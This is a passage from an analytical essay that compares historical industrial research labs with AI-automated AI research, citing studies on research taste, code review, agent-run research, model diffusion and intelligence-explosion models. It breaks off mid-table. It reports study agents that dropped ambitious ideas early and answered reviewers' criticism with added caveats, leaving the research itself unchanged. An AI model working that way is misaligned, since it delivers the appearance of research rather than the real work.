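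*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) points out that AI systems have also had great success with hard open problems in mathematics. A lack of creativity therefore probably does not fully explain the weak results on InnovationEval. A famous open problem comes with a clear question that people already care about, and other mathematicians can check a proposed proof. Research on training methods has neither advantage.

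### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers directly tested how well AI models choose research questions, though in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a convincing way to answer it. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. They preferred the designs of most leading models released in 2026 to his, but mostly preferred his questions.

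The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so the models' weakness here is hard to interpret. The models may not have learned what makes a question important, or political scientists may have no shared standard for a model to learn. Hall and Myers leave both possibilities open. The second would help explain why Du Pont's executives kept changing their minds despite decades of experience.

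AI safety researchers agree with one another more than that, at least when they feel sure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) kept 92 pairs of research proposals on which experienced researchers had strong opinions after discussion. Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, while another human would pick it an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

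These percentages can be put on the same scale as laboratory tests. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve and the pairs are random, then

chance of picking the better one = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π

A 60% success rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and a 77% rate to about 0.75. A manager who takes the proposal a judge ranks highest out of ten would on average get one about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean with the weaker judge and about 1.2 with the stronger one. These figures probably overstate how good both judges are, because Baig and colleagues left out the pairs that researchers found hard to separate. They also assume the researchers' preferences are correct, which Mees would have warned against.

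AI judgements of novelty are also unreliable because small changes in how researchers set up the evaluation can produce very different verdicts, according to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*

### Dividing work among agents

Dividing the work seems to be the easiest of the three tasks to automate. An AI agent can start other agents, give each a job and collect the results, and none of them needs a royalty or might leave for a competitor. The benefit of dividing the work is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the *TasteVal* tasks alone, both designing the experiments and writing the code, and compared this with the usual arrangement, which splits those jobs between separate agents. Claude was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts when it worked alone and 0.84 times as efficient when the work was divided, a difference that could easily be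 due to chance. Dividing the work cost nearly twice as much.

The old firms divided work partly because no single chemist could know enough about dyes, drugs and machinery. Copies of one model all know the same things, so they gain less from specialising. They can still work in parallel, but the *TasteVal* tasks allow only one experiment at a time, so they can't be used to measure how much that helps.

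### Judging code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study counted the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer got into the product. By April 2026 the average developer was getting in 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the firm, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

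The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with human comments therefore rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Meanwhile, the share that received automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

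Output doubled despite a shortage of reviewers because the firm accepted less human checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that measure misses flaws nobody has noticed, and He and colleagues could not measure how easy the new code will be to maintain.

AI developers' public code shows a similar tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from contributors it calls "fleet operators". But people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before automation tools were in use, so automation can't explain the whole difference from other contributors.

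Teams probably turn to AI review because they have more changes to check, as interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest. Most developers in that study still kept some control. While 79% used AI to understand a change, at most 23% let it write review comments by itself.

### Judging research

Research is harder to check than code, because no automatic test can determine whether a conclusion is interesting or even follows from the evidence. Suppose checking a result takes a researcher a tenth as long as producing it. A company that insists on human checks could get at most ten times as many checked results from the same people, however many AI agents it ran. If misleading write-ups like those in InnovationEval raise the checking time to half the production time, the limit falls to twice as many. AI reviewers could remove the limit,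 but only if the company can trust them.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the whole research process. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for AI use, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

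The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They gave up on ideas after weak negative results, whereas Langmuir kept working with nitrogen after it made his lamp worse because he had reason to think he could fix the problem.

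This is a small study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviewers listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims without changing the research. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether this reviewer had good judgement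 or would have rejected a good paper too.

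## How the labs and their results spread

When Baron published his account of Bayer's laboratories in 1909, German dye firms had had research labs for more than 25 years. Few American companies had one, so a lack of information was probably not the main obstacle to starting one. The labs' discoveries spread on a different timetable. A firm that wanted to make synthetic ammonia faced different difficulties from one that wanted to set up a research department.

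### Why most American firms waited until the 1920s

*The Discursive Legitimation of New Ideas* (Pithan, 2019) traces the spread of American labs up to 1930. Firms founded them in growing numbers from 1890, and fastest between 1919 and 1928. Part of that boom was probably relabeling, since the National Research Council let firms decide what counted as research. Pithan suspects that after the war some began to call a machine shop or testing room a research laboratory. The founding dates come from the council's directories of 1940 and later. These omit about 12% of all the labs the council ever listed, which appear only in earlier editions, so the counts for the early years are too low.

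A shortage of trained people could explain part of the delay. Germany had a growing number of academic chemists when its dye firms set up their labs. By the end of the nineteenth century, American universities were also producing more scientists than they could employ. The surplus was enough to staff a few pioneering labs, but perhaps not hundreds. The supply of graduates made labs possible but doesn't explain why firms wanted them.

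Germany's first national patent law, passed in 1877, gave firms a reason to set up research labs. Dye makers now needed chemists who could judge competitors' patents and produce inventions of their own. Homburg dates the first labs to a period that begins that same year. But the United States had protected patents for decades without getting research labs, and its busy market in patents let firms buy inventions instead of employing inventors.

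That alternative looked worse to General Electric in the late 1890s, because its own electrical patents were about to expire and European inventors were working on better lamps. Its chief engineer, Charles Steinmetz, asked for a chemical laboratory in 1897 and again in 1898, and management turned him down. He succeeded after enlisting the company's patent lawyer, Albert Davis, who argued that if someone else developed the new mercury-vapour lamp first, General Electric would have to spend large sums on patents. Lockwood had made the opposite calculation at American Bell fifteen years earlier. Even then, the directors agreed to the lab only on condition that the company found the right man to run it.

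The First World War probably sped up a change that was already under way. General Electric, Du Pont, AT&T and Kodak had all started organised research by 1912. The war cut off German dyes and drugs, and it fits the dates of the boom best, since the surge in new labs began as soon as it ended. But the chemical, glass, rubber and petroleum industries together founded only about 40% of the labs that opened between 1899 and 1946, and many of the others belonged to industries that had depended much less on Germany.

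Pithan's own explanation is that Americans came to credit scientists instead of inventors with producing progress. He studied articles on chemistry published around seven events between 1895 and 1922. The articles presented university-trained chemists as the only people who could apply the scientific method, and the laboratory as the place to do it, but they did not tie the laboratory to a university. Pithan argues that this made it natural for a company to build its own laboratory rather than hire a single chemist or keep an inventor on retainer.

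The articles are better evidence of what chemists wanted people to believe than of what persuaded the executives who paid for labs. Pithan chose mainly scientific and professional publications and did not study what businessmen wrote. Inventors, whom the scientists were supposedly replacing, hardly appear in the articles. At General Electric, the cost of buying patents seems to have mattered more than the prestige of science.

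Kodak supports Pithan's argument better. Its founder, George Eastman, already believed in science and agreed to expect nothing from Kenneth Mees's laboratory for ten years. By one account, a conversation with Carl Duisberg of Bayer had shown Eastman that he was behind his German competitors, and he may also have wanted the prestige of having a laboratory.

Pithan concludes that the pioneers did not copy one another. General Electric did not model its lab on Edison's, and although Steinmetz had studied in Germany, no document shows that he knew about the German labs. That conclusion may be too strong, since Pithan also cites the historian Leonard Reich, who thought General Electric's example surely influenced AT&T. But each company seems to have worked out its own version, with different people in charge and the lab at a different level of the company. A firm could learn from a book that research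 labs existed, but it still had to decide who would control its lab and how to get the results into the factory.

### The merger wave of 1895 to 1904

The growth of big business might explain the labs, because large firms could spread the cost of research over more sales. But successful research also makes firms large, so it is hard to tell which caused which. *Factories of Ideas* (Creanza, 2025) addresses this problem by studying a period when American firms became large for other reasons.

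More than 2,600 firms combined between 1895 and 1904. The Sherman Act of 1890 had prohibited cartels, but the courts made clear from 1895 that mergers were still legal. After a depression with ruinous price wars, competitors who could no longer legally agree on prices merged instead. Creanza argues that they wanted to control prices and had no particular interest in research. The harvester makers McCormick and Deering, for example, merged with three smaller rivals in 1902 to form International Harvester. The five had together received about 13 patents a year, and the new company averaged 48.

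Creanza reconstructed 265 mergers from handwritten worksheets that the economist Ralph Nelson had compiled in the 1950s. For the years before each merger, he added up the patents of all the firms that would take part. He then compared the merged companies with medium-sized firms in the same broad field of technology that had not merged, weighting the unmerged firms so that the two groups' earlier patent counts matched. The groups had followed similar trends before 1895, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without the mergers.

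Among companies that had patented before, a merger added about 6 patents a year, roughly a fourfold increase. It also added 0.56 breakthroughs a year (95% interval 0.21 to 0.92), about a sixfold increase from a very low level. Breakthroughs are patents in the top tenth on the wording-based measure that also supported Hartog and colleagues' count of novel patents. The gains took 15 to 20 years to peak, which would place many of them in the 1910s and early 1920s.

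The best objection is that the merged companies may have been about to become more inventive anyway. In slides from July 2026, Creanza adds a comparison with mergers that promoters announced but never completed. Patenting rose at the firms that merged and stayed flat at the firms in the failed deals. This is a stronger test because both groups had planned to merge. However, a deal may fail because one of the firms is in trouble. Neither comparison separates the effect of size from that of market power, since the mergers increased both.

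The effect on the founding of labs is less certain. By 1930, 35.4% of the merged companies with earlier patents had a lab with a known founding date, against 2.6% of the firms they were compared with. Creanza estimates that merging raised the chance of having one by 16 percentage points on average over the years after 1895. But these merged companies combined about 14 firms each. If 14 separate firms each had a 2.6% chance of having a lab, the chance that at least one of them did would be

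1 − 0.974^14 ≈ 31%

which is close to the merged companies' 35%. This is rough, because many mergers were smaller than the average and some of the separate firms would have gone out of business. Still, the mergers may have produced larger labs without producing many more of them. Creanza's patent results don't have this problem. When he grouped unmerged firms into imaginary mergers and used those for comparison, the estimates hardly changed. He could not do the same for labs because too few firms had one.

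Mergers also can't directly account for the number of labs. Even if we include labs without founding dates and count through 1946, fewer than a hundred of the merged companies had a lab, whereas the council's directory already listed 2,264 labs in 1940. Pithan cites work by David Mowery showing that large chemical firms took up research first and smaller ones followed. Outside chemicals, large firms employed fewer researchers for their size than small firms did. So big business helps explain which firms went first, but it explains much less about why labs became common.

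Where merged companies opened labs, the labs seem to have contributed to the extra breakthroughs. About half came from inventors who lived within 50 kilometres of one of their company's labs. Another 30% came from inventors further away whose patents went to companies with labs, which fits the evidence that labs were good at choosing what to buy.

Creanza also followed individual inventors as they changed employers. Companies with labs did not employ systematically better inventors, but an inventor's patent output, weighted by quality, rose by about 13% after joining such a company. This is the best evidence so far that labs themselves made a difference, because Hartog and colleagues could not separate the effect of labs from that of the people they hired. The gain is modest, and inventors may have moved when their work was starting to go well.

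Creanza estimates that the mergers raised the number of breakthroughs nationwide between 1905 and 1940 by 13%, or about 13,000. He estimates that they raised the number by 30% in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, and lowered it by almost 7% in other fields. He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and the period includes the Depression, which also affected inventors. A permanent 13% increase in important inventions would be a large effect for a change in business organisation, but it is far from runaway growth.

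### German patents in American hands

Before the First World War, German firms held most American patents on synthetic organic chemicals. The US government seized these patents during the war, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms. The licences gave competitors the legal right to use the German labs' results, along with a published description of each.

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested whether the licensed German patents led Americans to patent more. They divided nearly 130,000 chemical patents among 7,248 narrow subclasses, 336 of which contained at least one licensed German patent, and checked whether American inventors began to patent more in those 336 than in the rest. Better schools and higher tariffs should have helped both groups of subclasses, so they can't easily explain a difference between the two.

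American patenting rose by about 20% more in the subclasses with licences. As a check, Moser and Voena looked for the same effect among French inventors, who could not obtain the licences, and found none. A simpler comparison of subclasses with and without a licence showed a gain of nearly 25%. That is about 0.15 extra patents a year in each licensed subclass, or at most about 50 a year across all 336.

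Firms took out most of their licences between 1919 and 1922, but the largest effects appear in patents granted after 1931. Moser and Voena put the delay at eight to nine years, including the two or three years the patent office usually took to process an application. The gain was close to 60% throughout the 1930s, but a study that stopped in 1926 would have found almost no effect.

Much of the delay probably came from know-how that the patents did not contain. *Patents, patriotism, and skilled in the art* (Steen, 2001) describes the government's 1923 suit against the Chemical Foundation over the patents. Moser and Voena cite Steen's account of Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, who tried during the case to make cinchophen, a gout drug, from the German patents and failed. His failure proves little by itself, since another chemist might have succeeded.

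Ammonia is better evidence. BASF had left critical information out of its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process, about twice as long as the four years BASF had needed to get from Haber's tabletop apparatus to a working plant. With dyes, too, patents could not replace experience, so Du Pont hired chemists away from Bayer in the early 1920s to get it.

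Moser and Voena found further signs of learning on the job in Du Pont's patents. Du Pont's own licences had about four times as much effect on its later patenting as other firms' licences did. Anyone could read the patents, so if the information in them had been enough, it should have mattered much less who held the licence. But Du Pont chose which patents to license, presumably in fields where it already planned to do research.

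Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. At least in this case, giving competitors access to old results did not stop German inventors from producing new ones.

### Bell's patents after 1956

A second test is the 1956 agreement that made AT&T license its existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matches patents from the Bell companies, AT&T's telephone group, with similar patents from other owners and compares how often later inventions built on each. After the agreement, later inventions built on the Bell patents more often than on the matched patents, and the difference lasted. In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that later inventions increased by 17% and found that young and small companies accounted for most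 of the increase.

The increase happened only outside telecommunications. Free patents were little use to a company that wanted to sell telephone equipment, because Bell still ran most of the country's telephones and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing arm. This lack of customers was a bigger obstacle than the patents had been. A maker of computers or hearing aids could find other customers.

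Bell's licensees had an advantage over the American dye makers. In 1952, four years before the agreement, Bell had invited companies with a transistor licence to a course on making transistors that included a factory visit. Many engineers who used the free patents after 1956 therefore worked in an industry that already had some of the know-how. How fast a lab's results spread depended on what competitors lacked besides a patent licence, which was sometimes the smallest obstacle.

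### The electric motor

Even after an invention reaches its users, they may take decades to get much out of it. The economist Paul David described the classic case, the electrification of factories, in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories. David and Wright write in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that manufacturing productivity growth sped up only after the First World War, when factories had reorganised around electric power.

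In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but did not change how the work was organized. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order the work required, and build light, single-storey factories that did not have to support heavy shafts.

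Owners had good reasons to wait. A factory built for steam still worked, and tearing it down for a moderate saving made little sense, so many switched to electricity only when they needed a new building. They also had to learn how to lay out an electric factory. Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* notes that such learning and investment can make productivity look worse at first, because the effort comes before the output.

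The rise in productivity after the First World War also coincided with the boom in research labs, so it's hard to say how much the labs and the electric motor each contributed. But the delay before the motor raised productivity is not in doubt, and more research would not have shortened it much. The motor already worked, but factory owners needed new buildings and a different way of working to benefit from it.

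### How quickly other developers match the best AI models

The lag between closed AI models, whose developers keep the trained numbers, or weights, private, and open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can run because the weights are published, is a rough measure of how fast AI results spread. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

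Open models used to take longer to catch up. On the composite score in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, they took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By December 2024, they had matched GPT-4o, released that May.

Four months may understate the gap in actual ability. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. The comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally before releasing them. But even a one-year gap would be much shorter than the decade American firms needed to copy BASF's ammonia process.

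Open weights spread more easily than German patents because they are the finished product. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can run and adapt it without knowing how the developer trained it, as if the Chemical Foundation had handed out working dye plants. The weights don't show how to build the next model, and developers guard that knowledge as BASF did. Anthropic had details removed from METR's assessment for this reason. The few developers that keep pace with the leaders already have their own researchers and a lot of computing power, so the short gap doesn't mean that the ability to do frontier research has spread widely.

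Some know-how may come only from having users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their customers. A developer that only publishes weights sees little of what people do with them. An earlier Interconnects article describes open models as always catching up, because closed models keep becoming good enough for new and more valuable tasks.

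A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, 8 points roughly double it. If progress speeds up while the gap stays at four months, the difference in ability grows.

### More code and a few more releases

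Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using records of when each developer used AI tools, they compared users with similar developers who did not use them. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, the individual changes that a developer saves to a project, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

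Most of this gain was lost before software reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the 180% increase in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They conclude that human work between writing code and releasing it holds back the rest, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The formula for researchers and experiments shows how restrictive this is. With equal weights on the two inputs, multiplying the AI input by 2.8 (an increase of 180%) raises output by

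(0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3) − 1 ≈ 24%

and an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases. If the estimate is right, better coding tools alone would add very little more, and further gains would have to come from speeding up or automating the human part.

The elasticity could change, however, because it describes how developers worked while these tools were new. A factory owner in 1900 who had swapped a steam engine for a motor could have measured a similarly small gain. Software teams may reorganise much sooner than factories did, because they don't have to wait for a building to wear out. The firm that He and colleagues studied had already let AI take over much of its code review. Releases are also a crude measure, since one may contain far more than another. But app use stayed flat, which suggests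 that the extra releases did not add much that people wanted.

These results also bear on the speed of AI research. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to, which Kwa took as evidence that their output had at least doubled. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside GitHub developers raised lines of code by 741%, also about eightfold, while releases rose by only 20%. Anthropic's figure, though, counts code that its engineers have put into use, and a research team doesn't have to find customers for an experiment. Even so, an eightfold increase in code can come with a small increase in finished work.

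### Which diffusion has become faster

Copying has become much faster. American chemists needed eight or nine years to make full use of the German patents, while AI developers now match one another's models within months. If one company sped up its research, others would therefore probably soon do the same, unless the speedup came from know-how or computing power they could not get.

New research tools also spread faster than the industrial lab did. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from a few percent to over 80% in about 16 months, while about forty years passed between the first German labs and the American boom. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because subscribing to a coding agent is a smaller step than founding a department. Companies that founded labs found it harder to decide who would control research and how its results would reach the rest of the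 firm. AI companies have only begun to face similar questions, such as which results to accept without a human check.

It is less clear whether the wider economy benefits any sooner. A 30% increase in app releases within a few years of the tools' arrival would be quick by the standards of the electric motor, but total app use has not risen. This delay can also affect funding for AI research. Developers need revenue, or investors who expect it, to keep adding chips for research, and customers will eventually pay only for what the software does for them. Customers need time to reorganise around a new model, even though its developer can use it for research the day training ends.

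## Where AI research differs from the old labs

The last premise of the sceptical argument is that AI research is like the old labs' research in the ways that matter. If it isn't, the labs' record has no bearing on AI. The two plainly differ in several ways, and most of the differences favour faster progress in AI, though usually by less than they first seem to.

### Researchers that can be copied

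An AI developer can start another copy of its best model within minutes, whereas Du Pont could hire a chemist only after a university had trained him for years. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

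These estimates assume that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. They also assume that OpenAI would use all its chips for running models, including those that serve its customers, which would lose it most of its income. But even a tenth of the lowest estimate is 200,000 researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands.

Copying AI researchers removes a limit that every old lab faced, so it makes acceleration more likely. The usual reply is that a million researchers can't all be useful at once, because they duplicate one another's work and have to solve some problems in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this constraint to the standard model as a ceiling on how well research inputs work in parallel. Runaway progress then also depends on how quickly better technology raises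 the ceiling.

Early figures from OpenAI suggest that experiments increase much less than AI use. According to the futurist Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On average, each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments. Tokens are a poor measure of labour, since a model can write a great deal and achieve little, and the count of experiments doesn't show whether researchers chose better ones. OpenAI also could not have run 124 times as many experiments without far more chips. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for AI use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

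### Speed and price

A chemist in 1900 thought no faster than one in 1850, but AIs that do research could be much faster than people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume 50 times human speed for future AI researchers, partly because the AIs would work around the clock.

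Researchers who think faster still have to wait for results. A large training run can take three months or more, and three months would feel like twelve and a half years to someone thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Chan and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but say it is unclear how much these would help.

The wait also limits how explosive growth can become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that capability can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round doubles capability and takes at least three months, capability grows at most 16-fold a year. Growth could still speed up if later rounds brought larger gains, but four years could not contain the infinitely many doublings that the simple formula for the AI loop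 implies.

AI labour also gets cheaper over time, whereas chemists' labour did not. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore buy far more research each year.

Developers haven't kept their budgets fixed, though. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites figures showing that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents per person per day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At the later rate, 250 working days would come to about $1.8 million per researcher. Lower prices help, but much of the benefit comes from tasks that nobody would have paid for earlier,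 and those are probably worth less than the tasks companies chose first.

### A product that does research

A new dye did not make anyone a better chemist, but a better AI model can be a better AI researcher, and its developer can put it to work immediately. Chan and colleagues base their case for a possible intelligence explosion on this loop. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 (the return to research effort) and a β of 1.01 (the rate at which ideas get harder to find). If AI does all the research, they assume that the effective number of researchers grows in step with the quality of the software. Each doubling of quality then multiplies the growth rate by

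2^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 1.31

so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Software would by then be about 360 times as good as at the start.

Chan and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence. For two of the three fields, the 90% intervals extend well below the level needed for acceleration. Economists have tested such equations mainly on technologies that grew by a few percent a year. Like Eth and Davidson's estimate, these estimates may attribute progress to researchers' work when it came from having more chips. On the other hand, they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They may also understate the value of greater ability, because many mediocre researchers may never replace one brilliant one.

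The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, and a shortage of computing power alone could reverse the result. Dividing λ by three, as Ho and Whitfill do to allow for a fixed stock of chips, lowers it to about 0.47, so each doubling takes nearly 50% longer than the one before. Chan and colleagues' case therefore depends more on whether AI researchers can get around the shortage of chips than on whether the loop exists, which few people deny.

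Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, though he calls his calibration tentative. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. A loop that needs to be ten times as strong may be many years from sustaining itself, while one that needs to be twice as strong might get there after a few new models.

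Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models now help to build their successors but expects friction to cancel out much of the gain. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI is good at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers make many improvements work together. He says over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that people were excited about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, but it never changed his job.

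Patel answers a similar objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). AI researchers do have general scores to improve, he says, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Improvements designed for one task also tend to help with others. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but turned out to be good at generating images too. He also cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

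This is a good reply to the claim that AI research has nothing general to measure. It is weaker on Lambert's point about combining improvements, because a change that raises one general score may worsen something the score doesn't cover. But AutoML is also a weak precedent. Its methods searched among options that people had specified, whereas current systems can read papers, write new code and decide what to try next.

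### Experiments without steel

Carl Bosch spent years learning to build a vessel that could hold hot hydrogen. By contrast, an AI developer tests a training method by running code on chips it already owns, and can use the same chips for something else an hour later. If the method works, the developer can use it without first designing a new kind of factory. A large training run can still fail, but computers remove much of the delay between an invention and its first full-scale use.

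AI chips are harder to add than most of the old labs' equipment. BASF could install another small reactor to test more catalysts. Chan and colleagues note that better AI hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. Until the new hardware arrives, a developer has to divide up its existing chips. Lambert expects people to keep arguing over who gets them, though he thinks this slows progress only slightly.

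Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can make their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research may work similarly, because an AI system can make a change and measure the effect. In biology the feedback is slower and more expensive, so AI might get much better at AI research without improving nearly as fast at finding drugs.

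### Shared blind spots

The old labs drew on people with different backgrounds. Kodak got its best-known colour film from two musicians, and General Electric hired both a metalworking specialist and a chemist interested in hot gases. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are likely to miss the same things.

This can matter even if each copy is very capable. If 50 researchers work on a problem independently and each has a 10% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. Now suppose that each copy of a model has a 20% chance of solving any given problem in one half of all problems, and no chance with the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, but even a million copies will never solve more than half of the problems.

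Lambert expects extra agents to stop helping for this reason, and because people have to supervise them. One researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, but few people can think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI managers could take over that job, but he expects them to have the same difficulty. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries that ideas will become more alike as everyone relies on the same or similar models, but suspects it is too early to say whether this will hurt AI companies.

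*An apple picking model for AI R&D* suggests that each generation of models quickly finds the improvements within its reach, then makes little progress until a stronger generation arrives. Running more copies of a model would find those improvements sooner but wouldn't find many more. Naam similarly argues that more agents mainly add speed, and that the gains from adding more shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether.

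However, at least one result suggests that a large swarm of agents can solve an extremely hard problem. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours according to Patel, and many people credit a swarm. But nobody has shown how well a smaller group with the same total computing power would have done.

A million copies of one model share blind spots, which makes them less useful than a million different researchers, but nobody has measured how much less. Developers can add variety by giving the copies different instructions or by mixing several models. The old labs weren't very varied either, since they mostly hired men with technical training.

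### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland offer a thought experiment for people who doubt that automated researchers would speed up progress much. They imagine three companies that each use a total of 10 million H100-years of computing power. (An H100-year is one H100, a type of AI chip, running for a year.) The last column below shows this total divided by the amount of human or AI working time.

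| Company | Staff | Ability | Time | H100-years per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | all at the median | 1 week | about 650,000 |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | the usual mix | 1 year | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | all world-class | 50 years | 1 |

NormalCorp is like a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they think AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly better, has to explain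 why the two steps differ.

The two steps are meant to be comparable. Adding people helps less in a large company, so the staff grows fivefold in the first step but 50-fold in the second. The comparison also assumes that the AI researchers are varied enough to find the best ideas, and it leaves out any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from training runs that last for years.

Even so, equal steps in labour bring equal steps in progress only under a particular assumption about substitution. With Greenblatt and Lifland's allowance for crowding, and ignoring differences in ability, SlowCorp has about 1/154 of NormalCorp's effective labour and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much. With equal weights on labour and experiments, the substitution formula gives these results:

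| Elasticity of substitution | SlowCorp is slower by a factor of | AutomatedCorp is faster by a factor of |
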